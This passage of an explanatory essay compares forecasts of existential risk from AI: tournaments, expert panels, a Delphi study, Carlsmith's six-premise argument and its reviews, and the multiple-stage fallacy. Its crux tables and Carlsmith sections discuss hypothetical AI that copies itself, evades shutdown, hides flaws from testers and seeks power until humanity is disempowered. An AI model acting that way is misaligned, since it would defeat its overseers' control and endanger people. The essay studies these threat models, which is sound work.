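The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. This suggests that part of the disagreement about AI comes from a broader disagreement about how fragile civilisation is.

Experts and superforecasters often made similar near-term forecasts about AI. For example, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. (AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, earlier than either group expected.) This five-year difference explains little of the eightfold difference between the groups' estimates of extinction risk.

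The participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. This favours the superforecasters if predicting others' views well goes with good long-range judgement. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own estimate is close to the typical answer will predict that answer well without any special insight. The typical answers here were low. As evidence on the other side, one reader of the announcement noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which both did well in a separate forecasting competition, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. These are only two examples, and the reader admitted noticing them partly because they supported his or her own view.

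Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and several later blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. This participant had a dozen teammates, most with anonymous usernames. Another doubted that anyone changes their mind about something so complicated in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls.

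About 51 percent of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may not have been typical of their fields. In the expert group, 42 percent had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a serious threat, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many of the specialists behind the expert median of 3 percent therefore probably had firm opinions before the tournament began.

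### Eight weeks of argument

Astral Codex Ten suggested a simpler reason for the failure: many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The study recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all given AI extinction a probability below 1 percent in the tournament and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the probability above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the results can't be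 taken as the views of superforecasters or experts in general.

The participants discussed their disagreement at length. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the opposing view. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists from organisations such as DeepMind.

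The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent takeover by machines that left most people alive and prosperous would not count. The estimates therefore cover a narrower set of outcomes than AI Impacts' questions about disempowerment. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think a takeover more likely than a collapse.

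At the start, the median estimate was 0.10 percent among the sceptics and 25 percent among the concerned. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected, so the debate was probably not the main reason for the change.

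### The reasons they gave

Each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The sceptics' most common argument was that extinction requires many separate things to go wrong within a few decades. Developers would have to build an extremely capable AI, it would have to acquire goals that made killing people worthwhile, safeguards would have to fail, and the AI would then have to succeed. The concerned participants thought that survival requires many things to go right, including a solution to a technical problem on which capable people have made little progress, and enough restraint from companies and governments that are racing each other. Both groups multiplied probabilities correctly, but they reached opposite conclusions because they started from different assumptions about what happens if nobody does anything special.

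The groups also used different historical comparisons. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought the arrival of a more intelligent species was a better comparison, since humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. Neither comparison is obviously right, because most new technologies have not threatened humanity, but none of them has been more intelligent than people.

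The two groups also disagreed about how much weight to give theory. Sceptics discounted long chains of reasoning about machines that did not exist, and one compared the other side's scenarios to the Y2K scare, when people feared computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. The concerned participants relied more on such reasoning, especially the argument for instrumental convergence.

Many sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult, even for an AI that could kill billions. To see how much this mattered, the organisers also asked about the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median rose to 1 percent and the concerned participants' to 32 percent. The difficulty of killing everyone therefore partly explains the sceptics' low estimates, but the two groups were still far apart on the 60 percent question.

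The sceptics still took the risk seriously. One described it as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes", and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of such a disaster as to a 25 percent chance.

### What could change their minds by 2030

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers proposed about 250. The organisers selected 33 to receive ten minutes of forecasting each and four to receive about an hour each.

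A good crux has to be reasonably likely and also has to matter if it happens. Suppose that a forecaster gives existential catastrophe a 20 percent chance. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that an AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and says her estimate would rise to 28 percent if it did. Her estimate if it does not happen then has to be

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 ≈ 0.157, or 15.7 percent.

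By the end of the decade, she will therefore be either eight points more worried or about four points less worried. An event that would terrify her but has a one in a thousand chance of happening would be a poor crux, because she would almost certainly learn nothing from it.

The next table gives median answers for seven of the questions. Before the groups considered any of them, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 25 percent and the sceptics' was 0.1 percent.

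| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Theoretical solution to alignment that most specialists accept | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
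| Declared war between major powers, lasting a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| AI changes or heavily influences an election result on its own initiative | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |

The best question for narrowing the disagreement was the first, which depends on tests by METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that checks AI systems for dangerous abilities, or by a similar group. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake, at 0.2 percent, and a concerned participant they call Yael, at 22.9 percent. If testers find the abilities, Blake barely moves and Yael goes up to 30.5 percent, so the gap widens from 22.7 points to about 30. If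 they do not, Yael drops to 19.4 percent and the gap shrinks to about 19. The pair's combined forecast gives the discovery a 22 percent chance, which makes the expected gap

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

That is about one point less than at the start. On the study's logarithmic measure, the question would remove about 5 percent of the disagreement.

Most of that small narrowing comes from the possibility that years of progress pass without a dangerous result, which would reassure the concerned participants a little. A dangerous result would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk only from 0.1 to 1 percent, and the median sceptic thought such a result very unlikely. Some concerned participants would find a dangerous result mildly reassuring, because it would mean that testing had worked while there was still time to respond.

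Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would pay attention if superforecasters became worried, and the concerned participants would if alignment researchers became less worried. The median sceptic would not be swayed at all if alignment researchers changed their minds. One explained that those researchers' arguments had not convinced him or her, so their changing sides would not mean much. Trusting one's own group more could be tribal loyalty, but it could also be sensible, because someone whose judgement you trust has probably learnt something if they change their mind.

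Some popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4 percent to 2030, or if the government required tests of AI systems before release. The median concerned participant saw a 43 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic saw a 2 percent chance. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would imply. Ten of the 22 thought it would be a sign of greater danger, while eight thought it would be a sign of less, reasoning that an economy could hardly grow so fast unless people had kept powerful AI under some control.

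The organisers asked about each event separately, so the 5 percent figure doesn't show how far the groups would converge if several surprising things happened together. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent also can't consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it at 1 percent or higher, because that possibility alone would push their present estimate above 0.1 percent. Low estimates therefore always look stable to the people who hold them, whether or not the estimates are right.

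### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming but disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The concerned participants gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The sceptics' median was 2450, with three of the 11 answering "never".

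Several sceptics expected a long tail of important jobs that machines could not do, as has happened with self-driving cars. They thought an AI would need much better robots to gain power over the physical world. They gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision, while the concerned gave 4 percent.

The organisers then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction through misuse or misalignment, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

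| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(The columns do not add up to 100 because the figures are medians.) Over the whole thousand years, the concerned participants gave a 40 percent chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics 30 percent. Most of this convergence comes from the broader definition of a bad outcome rather than the longer period, so it does not show that the two groups agree about the danger and disagree only about its date. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the broader outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high. Extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio further, to about 1.3.

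The broader outcomes also include many scenarios that don't involve rogue AI. The sceptics put the chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100 at 4 percent, compared with 2 percent among the concerned participants. For the outcome closest to rogue AI, in which an AI deliberately causes extinction by 2100, the median estimate was 12 percent among the concerned participants and 0.02 percent among the sceptics.

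### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive rounds. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports forecasts from April and May 2026 for AGI under a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

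The median forecast was an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that such an AI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, so AGI becomes more likely than not somewhat after 2050.

Superforecasters on this panel expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do. If the panel resembles the people who took part in 2022, superforecasters can't be less worried about extinction because they think AGI is further away.

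Forecasters on Metaculus, where anyone can register and build a track record, expect AGI much earlier than the expert panel does. In July 2026, the site listed forecasts of 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Both questions require a single system to pass a short list of tests. The tests for the later date include a long conversation with suspicious judges and the assembly of a model car. A system might pass them all and still do worse legal work than a good lawyer, so the definitions probably explain part of the 18-year difference from the expert panel. Self-selection among the forecasters may explain some of the rest.

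### Slow and rapid progress

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe, using the same definition as in 2022. Participants gave answers for different scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers.

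| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the panel's forecasts, rapid progress makes the risk five times as high by 2050 and by 2100, and about twelve times as high by 2030. Optimists and pessimists both said this was because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller accidents to provoke protective laws first. The median panellist gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

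The experts clearly think that timing matters, but these figures show that it can explain little of the wider disagreement. If two people accepted the median expert's answers, one certain of rapid progress to 2030 and the other of slow progress, they would put the risk by 2100 at 10 and 2 percent respectively. Disagreement about the speed of progress could therefore produce a fivefold gap, but the gap between the two groups in the 2023 study was about 170-fold. The 2022 tournament also suggests that timing explains little of the disagreement. When the organisers asked participants to assume AGI by 2070, the experts' median for extinction was still six times the superforecasters'.

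A world with rapid AI progress probably differs from a slower one in other ways too, such as how fiercely companies and countries compete, so the figures don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. The slow scenario also describes AI only up to 2030. An expert who accepts it can still expect human-level AI in 2040, which may be why the estimated risk by 2100 doesn't fall below 2 percent.

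The 2026 experts were less worried than the 2022 experts. Even if progress is rapid, their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 10 percent, below the 12 percent from the 2022 tournament. If progress is slow, their estimate was 2 percent, close to the superforecasters' 2022 estimate. A different mix of experts is a more likely explanation for the drop than reassurance from four years of news about AI.

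The panel's superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050, compared with 62 percent among experts and 35 percent among the public. Superforecasters expect serious accidents, but many of them doubt that an accident would lead to human extinction.

### A Delphi study with a lower threshold

Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the group answered, and then answer again. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most famous person in the group. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. After each round, participants saw charts of everyone's ratings and could read the anonymous comments.

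Experts rated only the risks in their own area, so each of the 24 risks received between 34 and 163 ratings. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to 2030. Assuming that organisations and governments take no new measures against AI risks, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17 percent for misaligned AI.

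These figures are far higher than any from the tournaments. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, and note that their own definition of a catastrophe was much looser. They counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable intangible harm, while the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths.

The threshold only partly explains the Delphi experts' higher estimates, because the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage had the same financial threshold and a much lower one for deaths. The panel's median expert gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, happens by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62 percent chance of the event by 2050 gives about 16 percent by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for dangerous capabilities alone, although their definition required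 20,000 times as many deaths. The comparison is rough, since the Delphi figures are means, not medians, and include intangible harms. Still, the Delphi experts seem to have been more pessimistic than the panel, perhaps because they were specialists in AI risk who rated their own specialities, and some had volunteered through a public form.

Combining the 24 risks into one large probability would also be a mistake. Treating 18 disasters with a 10 percent chance each as independent would give an 85 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.9^18), but the categories overlap and many of the same failures would cause several disasters at once. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability and warn against inferring one.

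The experts also rated a second scenario in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Their average estimate fell to 12 percent for dangerous capabilities and 9 percent for misaligned AI. The study did not define those efforts, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing system. Still, the drop of nearly half suggests that the experts generally thought measures short of a complete halt to AI development could help prevent disaster.

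## Estimates built from a chain of steps

Most tournament participants gave one number for the whole path from today's AI to a catastrophe. A forecaster can instead divide the path into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the probabilities. Readers who dislike the result can then replace the figure for any step they disagree with. The best-known calculation of this sort is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will take so much power that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

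### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand what power over people would let them do. An APS system could be much less capable than HLMI, which has to beat human workers at every task.

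Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
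| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent.

Carlsmith took his 65 percent estimate for feasibility from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other research at Open Philanthropy. He does not argue for the number and invites readers to substitute their own. He puts the probability of strong incentives at 80 percent because many valuable tasks seem to require planning. The other 20 percent mostly reflects the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised programs can do those tasks just as well.

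He found the premise about alignment the hardest to judge. He expects it to be very difficult to build an AI that would never seek power under any circumstances, but developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before release, unless the AI hides them. But developers might wrongly conclude that a very profitable system is safe, or release it despite their doubts because a competitor would otherwise release one first.

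The trillion-dollar threshold is lower than it sounds. Carlsmith compares it to about six Hurricane Katrinas and cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. He gives this step a 65 percent probability because he expects smaller accidents to come first and doubts that every company and government would respond to them. The next step, from a very expensive disaster to the disempowerment of everyone, is much larger, and he thinks humanity would more likely than not prevent it. He admits he had not thought much about the 95 percent he gives the final step.

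### How far the answer moves

Changing a single premise by ten percentage points makes little difference to the result.

| Premise changed | Result if ten points higher | Result if ten points lower |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Incentives | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Alignment difficulty | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Disempowerment | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Catastrophe | 5.4% (at 100%) | 4.6% |
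| All six | 12.7% | 1.6% |

A ten-point change matters most when it is made to one of the two premises at 40 percent, because ten points is a quarter of 40 but only an eighth of 80. Changing all six premises in the same direction has a much larger effect. A forecaster who is ten points more pessimistic than Carlsmith on every premise gets a risk estimate nearly eight times that of one who is ten points more optimistic, although each might think the other's individual figures reasonable.

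Carlsmith ran a similar test with high and low values he considered plausible, and his results ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His best guess varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which arguments he had in mind. He also says this guess may be unreliable because detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and because most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

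In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. He gave no reason for the change and no new figures for the premises. Even if he had become certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, the result would have risen only to 7.9 percent, so he must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise. Faster AI progress could still explain both a higher estimate of feasibility and the greater pessimism about later premises, since it would leave less time to learn how to control AI and more years before 2070 in which control could fail.

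### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked people to review the report and estimate the probability of each of its premises. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), some of them added later. The overall estimates ran from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. The median was about 3 percent, a little below Carlsmith's original figure, and the mean was about 17 percent.

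The table covers ten of the twelve reviewers. The last column is the overall estimate divided by the estimate for feasibility, which gives the risk each reviewer saw if people could build APS systems by 2070. Carlsmith's figure on this measure was 8 percent.

| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe if feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | over 77% | about 90% |
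| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |

Wallace, a philosopher, gave a low overall estimate only because he doubted that anyone could build APS systems by 2070. If they could, he put the danger at more than twice Carlsmith's estimate. The software engineer gave the same overall estimate as Wallace for nearly the opposite reasons. He or she was 90 percent sure that APS systems would be feasible, but expected accidents and public reaction to lead to corrections before any system did a trillion dollars of damage.

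Timing accounts for only a small part of the spread. The largest figure is nine times the smallest in the second column and nearly seventy times the smallest in the last. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select AI systems that do not seek power. Aschenbrenner expected people to regain control of most systems that misbehaved, and suspected that any they could not correct would have only subtly wrong values. Kokotajlo considered disempowerment almost certain once power-seeking systems had done serious damage.

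The two reviewers missing from the table gave estimates below 0.001 percent. One of them, a philosopher, arrived at 0.00002 percent, mainly by assigning 0.1 percent to the premise about alignment difficulty and 0.5 percent to the one about disempowerment. With Carlsmith's 40 percent for both premises and the reviewer's own figures for the rest, the result would have been 0.7 percent, 32,000 times as high. One reader of the reviews on LessWrong suggested that forecasters should perhaps be more hesitant about very low probabilities in a chain than about very high ones. This makes mathematical sense, because raising a premise from 40 percent to certainty multiplies the answer by only 2.5, while lowering it to 0.1 percent divides the answer by 400.

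### Superforecasters on the same premises

Many of the reviewers already worked on AI risk or moved in the same circles as Carlsmith. To get estimates from outside this group, Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 to Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, to have them assign probabilities to the same premises. Ten of the 21 superforecasters it recruited were also AI experts. They all worked alone at first, in September 2022. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and other superforecasters joined in, and collected final answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the results.

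| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Working alone, 2022 (median) | After discussion, 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including the difficulty of alignment. Their final medians for the first four premises multiply to about 10 percent, compared with his 13.5 percent, so they nearly agreed with him on the chance that AI systems will seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The product for permanent disempowerment is 0.5 percent for the superforecasters and 5.4 percent for Carlsmith, so their disagreement about the overall risk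 is mainly about whether people could recover from a serious loss of control.

The last premise is also partly a moral question. The median superforecaster saw a 40 percent chance that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe, perhaps because some of them could imagine people living well under machines. Carlsmith thinks a good forecasting record is little help with such a question. This premise affects the result less than the one before it. Replacing the superforecasters' 40 percent with Carlsmith's 95 percent would raise the product of their estimates to only about 0.5 percent.

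In answer to further questions from Good Judgment, the superforecasters gave AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. They saw a 6 percent chance that, if it arrives by then, people will lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 percent, more than twice their estimate from the six premises. The longer period probably explains much of the difference.

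Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. But he accepted that he had to adjust somewhat, since he would have become more worried if their estimates had been high.

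### The multiple-stage objection

The superforecasters' final overall estimate was 1 percent, but their median estimates for the six premises multiply to only 0.2 percent. Critics of step-by-step estimates would expect such a gap. Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough things that have to happen first, and he calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

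Yudkowsky's example in *the multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican presidential candidate, and put his chance at 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. That doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, but Yudkowsky objects to how Silver arrived at the number.

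Yudkowsky's main criticism, quoted in full in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), is that forecasters multiply the wrong probabilities. They should estimate the chance of each later stage as if every earlier stage had already happened. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by what he believed about Trump in 2015. If Trump had already won a string of primaries, he would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver thought he was.

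A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a disaster happens only if three safeguards all fail. The world is equally likely to be careful, in which case each safeguard has a 10 percent chance of failing, or careless, in which case each has a 90 percent chance. Someone who doesn't know which world they live in should give each safeguard, taken alone, a 50 percent chance of failing. Multiplying these figures gives

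0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5 percent.

But the true probability is the average of the two worlds:

0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.365, or 36.5 percent.

The first calculation is wrong because the failure of one safeguard is strong evidence that the world is careless, which makes the next failure more likely. After one failure the chance of a second is 82 percent, and after two the chance of a third is 89 percent. Multiplying 0.50 by 0.82 and 0.89 gives the right answer, so the method is sound. But it requires people to imagine how much they would have learnt by each stage, which is difficult.

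Another problem is that many people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100 percent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that, over enough steps, this can push the estimate for anything towards zero, and that readers who have studied overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake. If each of six steps really has a 95 percent chance, the result should be 74 percent, but a cautious person who writes 80 percent for each step gets 26 percent.

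A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. If Carlsmith's six steps have a 5 percent chance, and there is a 4 percent chance of catastrophe by some other route whenever they do not all happen, the total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.088, or 8.8 percent.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith raised all three problems in his report. He agrees that his result is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because somebody might, for example, deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add one or two percentage points for such cases. He also thinks his six premises capture his main uncertainties, and says he would be much less worried if one of them proved false.

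To see whether the number of steps had lowered his answer, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product is 4.6 percent, slightly less than in the six-premise version. He rewrote it again to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95 percent. These checks are weak evidence, as he concedes, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and knew their result.

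Carlsmith's better argument, which he made in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, is that judging the whole question at once has the same weakness, because a forecaster may overlook how many things have to happen. Some outcomes do require a long series of events, and leaving those events unlisted doesn't make the outcomes more likely.

The reviews give some idea of the size of the effect. Kokotajlo, who shared the worry about multiple stages, gave six figures that multiply to 44 percent but an overall estimate of 65 percent. If the difference is due to the format, the chain lowered his answer by about a third. That is a large error for one person but very small compared with the roughly 160-fold gap between his estimate and Garfinkel's, so most of the disagreement among the reviewers has to come from their views about AI.

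Two of the superforecasters' answers show that the format can also fail badly. One gave an overall estimate of 15 percent, but that forecaster's figures for the six premises multiply to 0.4 percent. The other gave 5 percent overall, but the premise figures multiply to only 0.007 percent. The second forecaster's figures for the last three premises were 7, 5 and 6 percent, which look like estimates of each event's total chance. If so, the forecaster forgot to assume that the earlier premises were true, the error that Yudkowsky mainly criticizes.

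The group's gap between 1 and 0.2 percent is harder to interpret, because the median of several products need not equal the product of the medians, even if everyone multiplies correctly. When the same forecasters worked alone in 2022, the gap was in the opposite direction. Their median overall estimate was 0.3 percent, while their medians for the premises multiply to 0.9 percent.

### Listing the steps to safety

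Soares, like the concerned participants in the 2023 study, thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, requires a long list of conditions. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his review of the report, he gave the three premises of the shorter version 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He thought even this was too low, partly because of the multiple-stage effect. Most of his hope came from the possibility that AGI would arrive later than he expected.

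In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) sets out the conditions for survival. A leading developer must have a safe way to use the first AGI, and enough time to do so before a less careful competitor catches up. Researchers must notice every fatal technical problem early enough to solve it. Managers must tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology. Soares puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes at more than 90 percent. He gives no probability for each condition, but ten independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance, would all hold only about 11 percent of the time.

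This calculation can go wrong in the same way as Carlsmith's. If the three safeguards in the earlier example were instead three things that must go right, multiplying three 50 percent chances together would put the chance of survival at 12.5 percent when it was really 36.5 percent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes a related error. If there are five independent routes to a disaster, each with a 2 percent chance, the total risk is about 10 percent, but rounding each chance up to 10 percent gives a total of 41 percent.

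Soares accepts that a civilisation able to meet one of his conditions is more likely to meet the rest, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. But he thinks humanity has already shown that it handles such problems badly, citing the American government's response to Covid-19, which at first included a ban on private testing. In his view, the correlation mostly means that people will fail to meet several conditions together. The chance of survival he still sees comes largely from the possibility that he is wrong about human competence.

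One reader, titotal, replied that Soares's argument relies on an unstated premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. This premise is close to the disempowerment step, to which Carlsmith gave 40 percent and the superforecasters gave 5 percent. If people would usually defeat such an AI, they could fail to meet several of Soares's conditions and still survive.

### Ord's one in ten

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at one in ten. This is the best-known estimate that does not use a chain of steps, and it is more than half of his total of one in six for all existential risks. He gave engineered and natural pandemics together about one in thirty, and climate change and nuclear war one in a thousand each.

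Ord started with about a one in two chance that AI would outperform humans at almost every task within the century, which he took to be the general view of experts. He then made an overall judgement of how badly its arrival might go. Dividing his final figure by the first gives an implied one in five chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. Ord's estimate can be written as a chain of two steps, but the second combines almost everything that Carlsmith tried to separate. A reader who disagrees cannot tell whether Ord is more worried about alignment, reckless companies or the difficulty of regaining control.

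The two methods nonetheless produced very similar results. Ord's 10 percent risk over a hundred years and Carlsmith's 5 percent risk between 2021 and 2070 both work out to about 0.105 percent a year. The agreement is less impressive because the estimates were not independent. Carlsmith had read Ord's book, took his definition of existential catastrophe from it and belonged to the same intellectual community.

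*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". He thought each could easily be three times too high or too low, which makes the range for AI about 3 to 30 percent.

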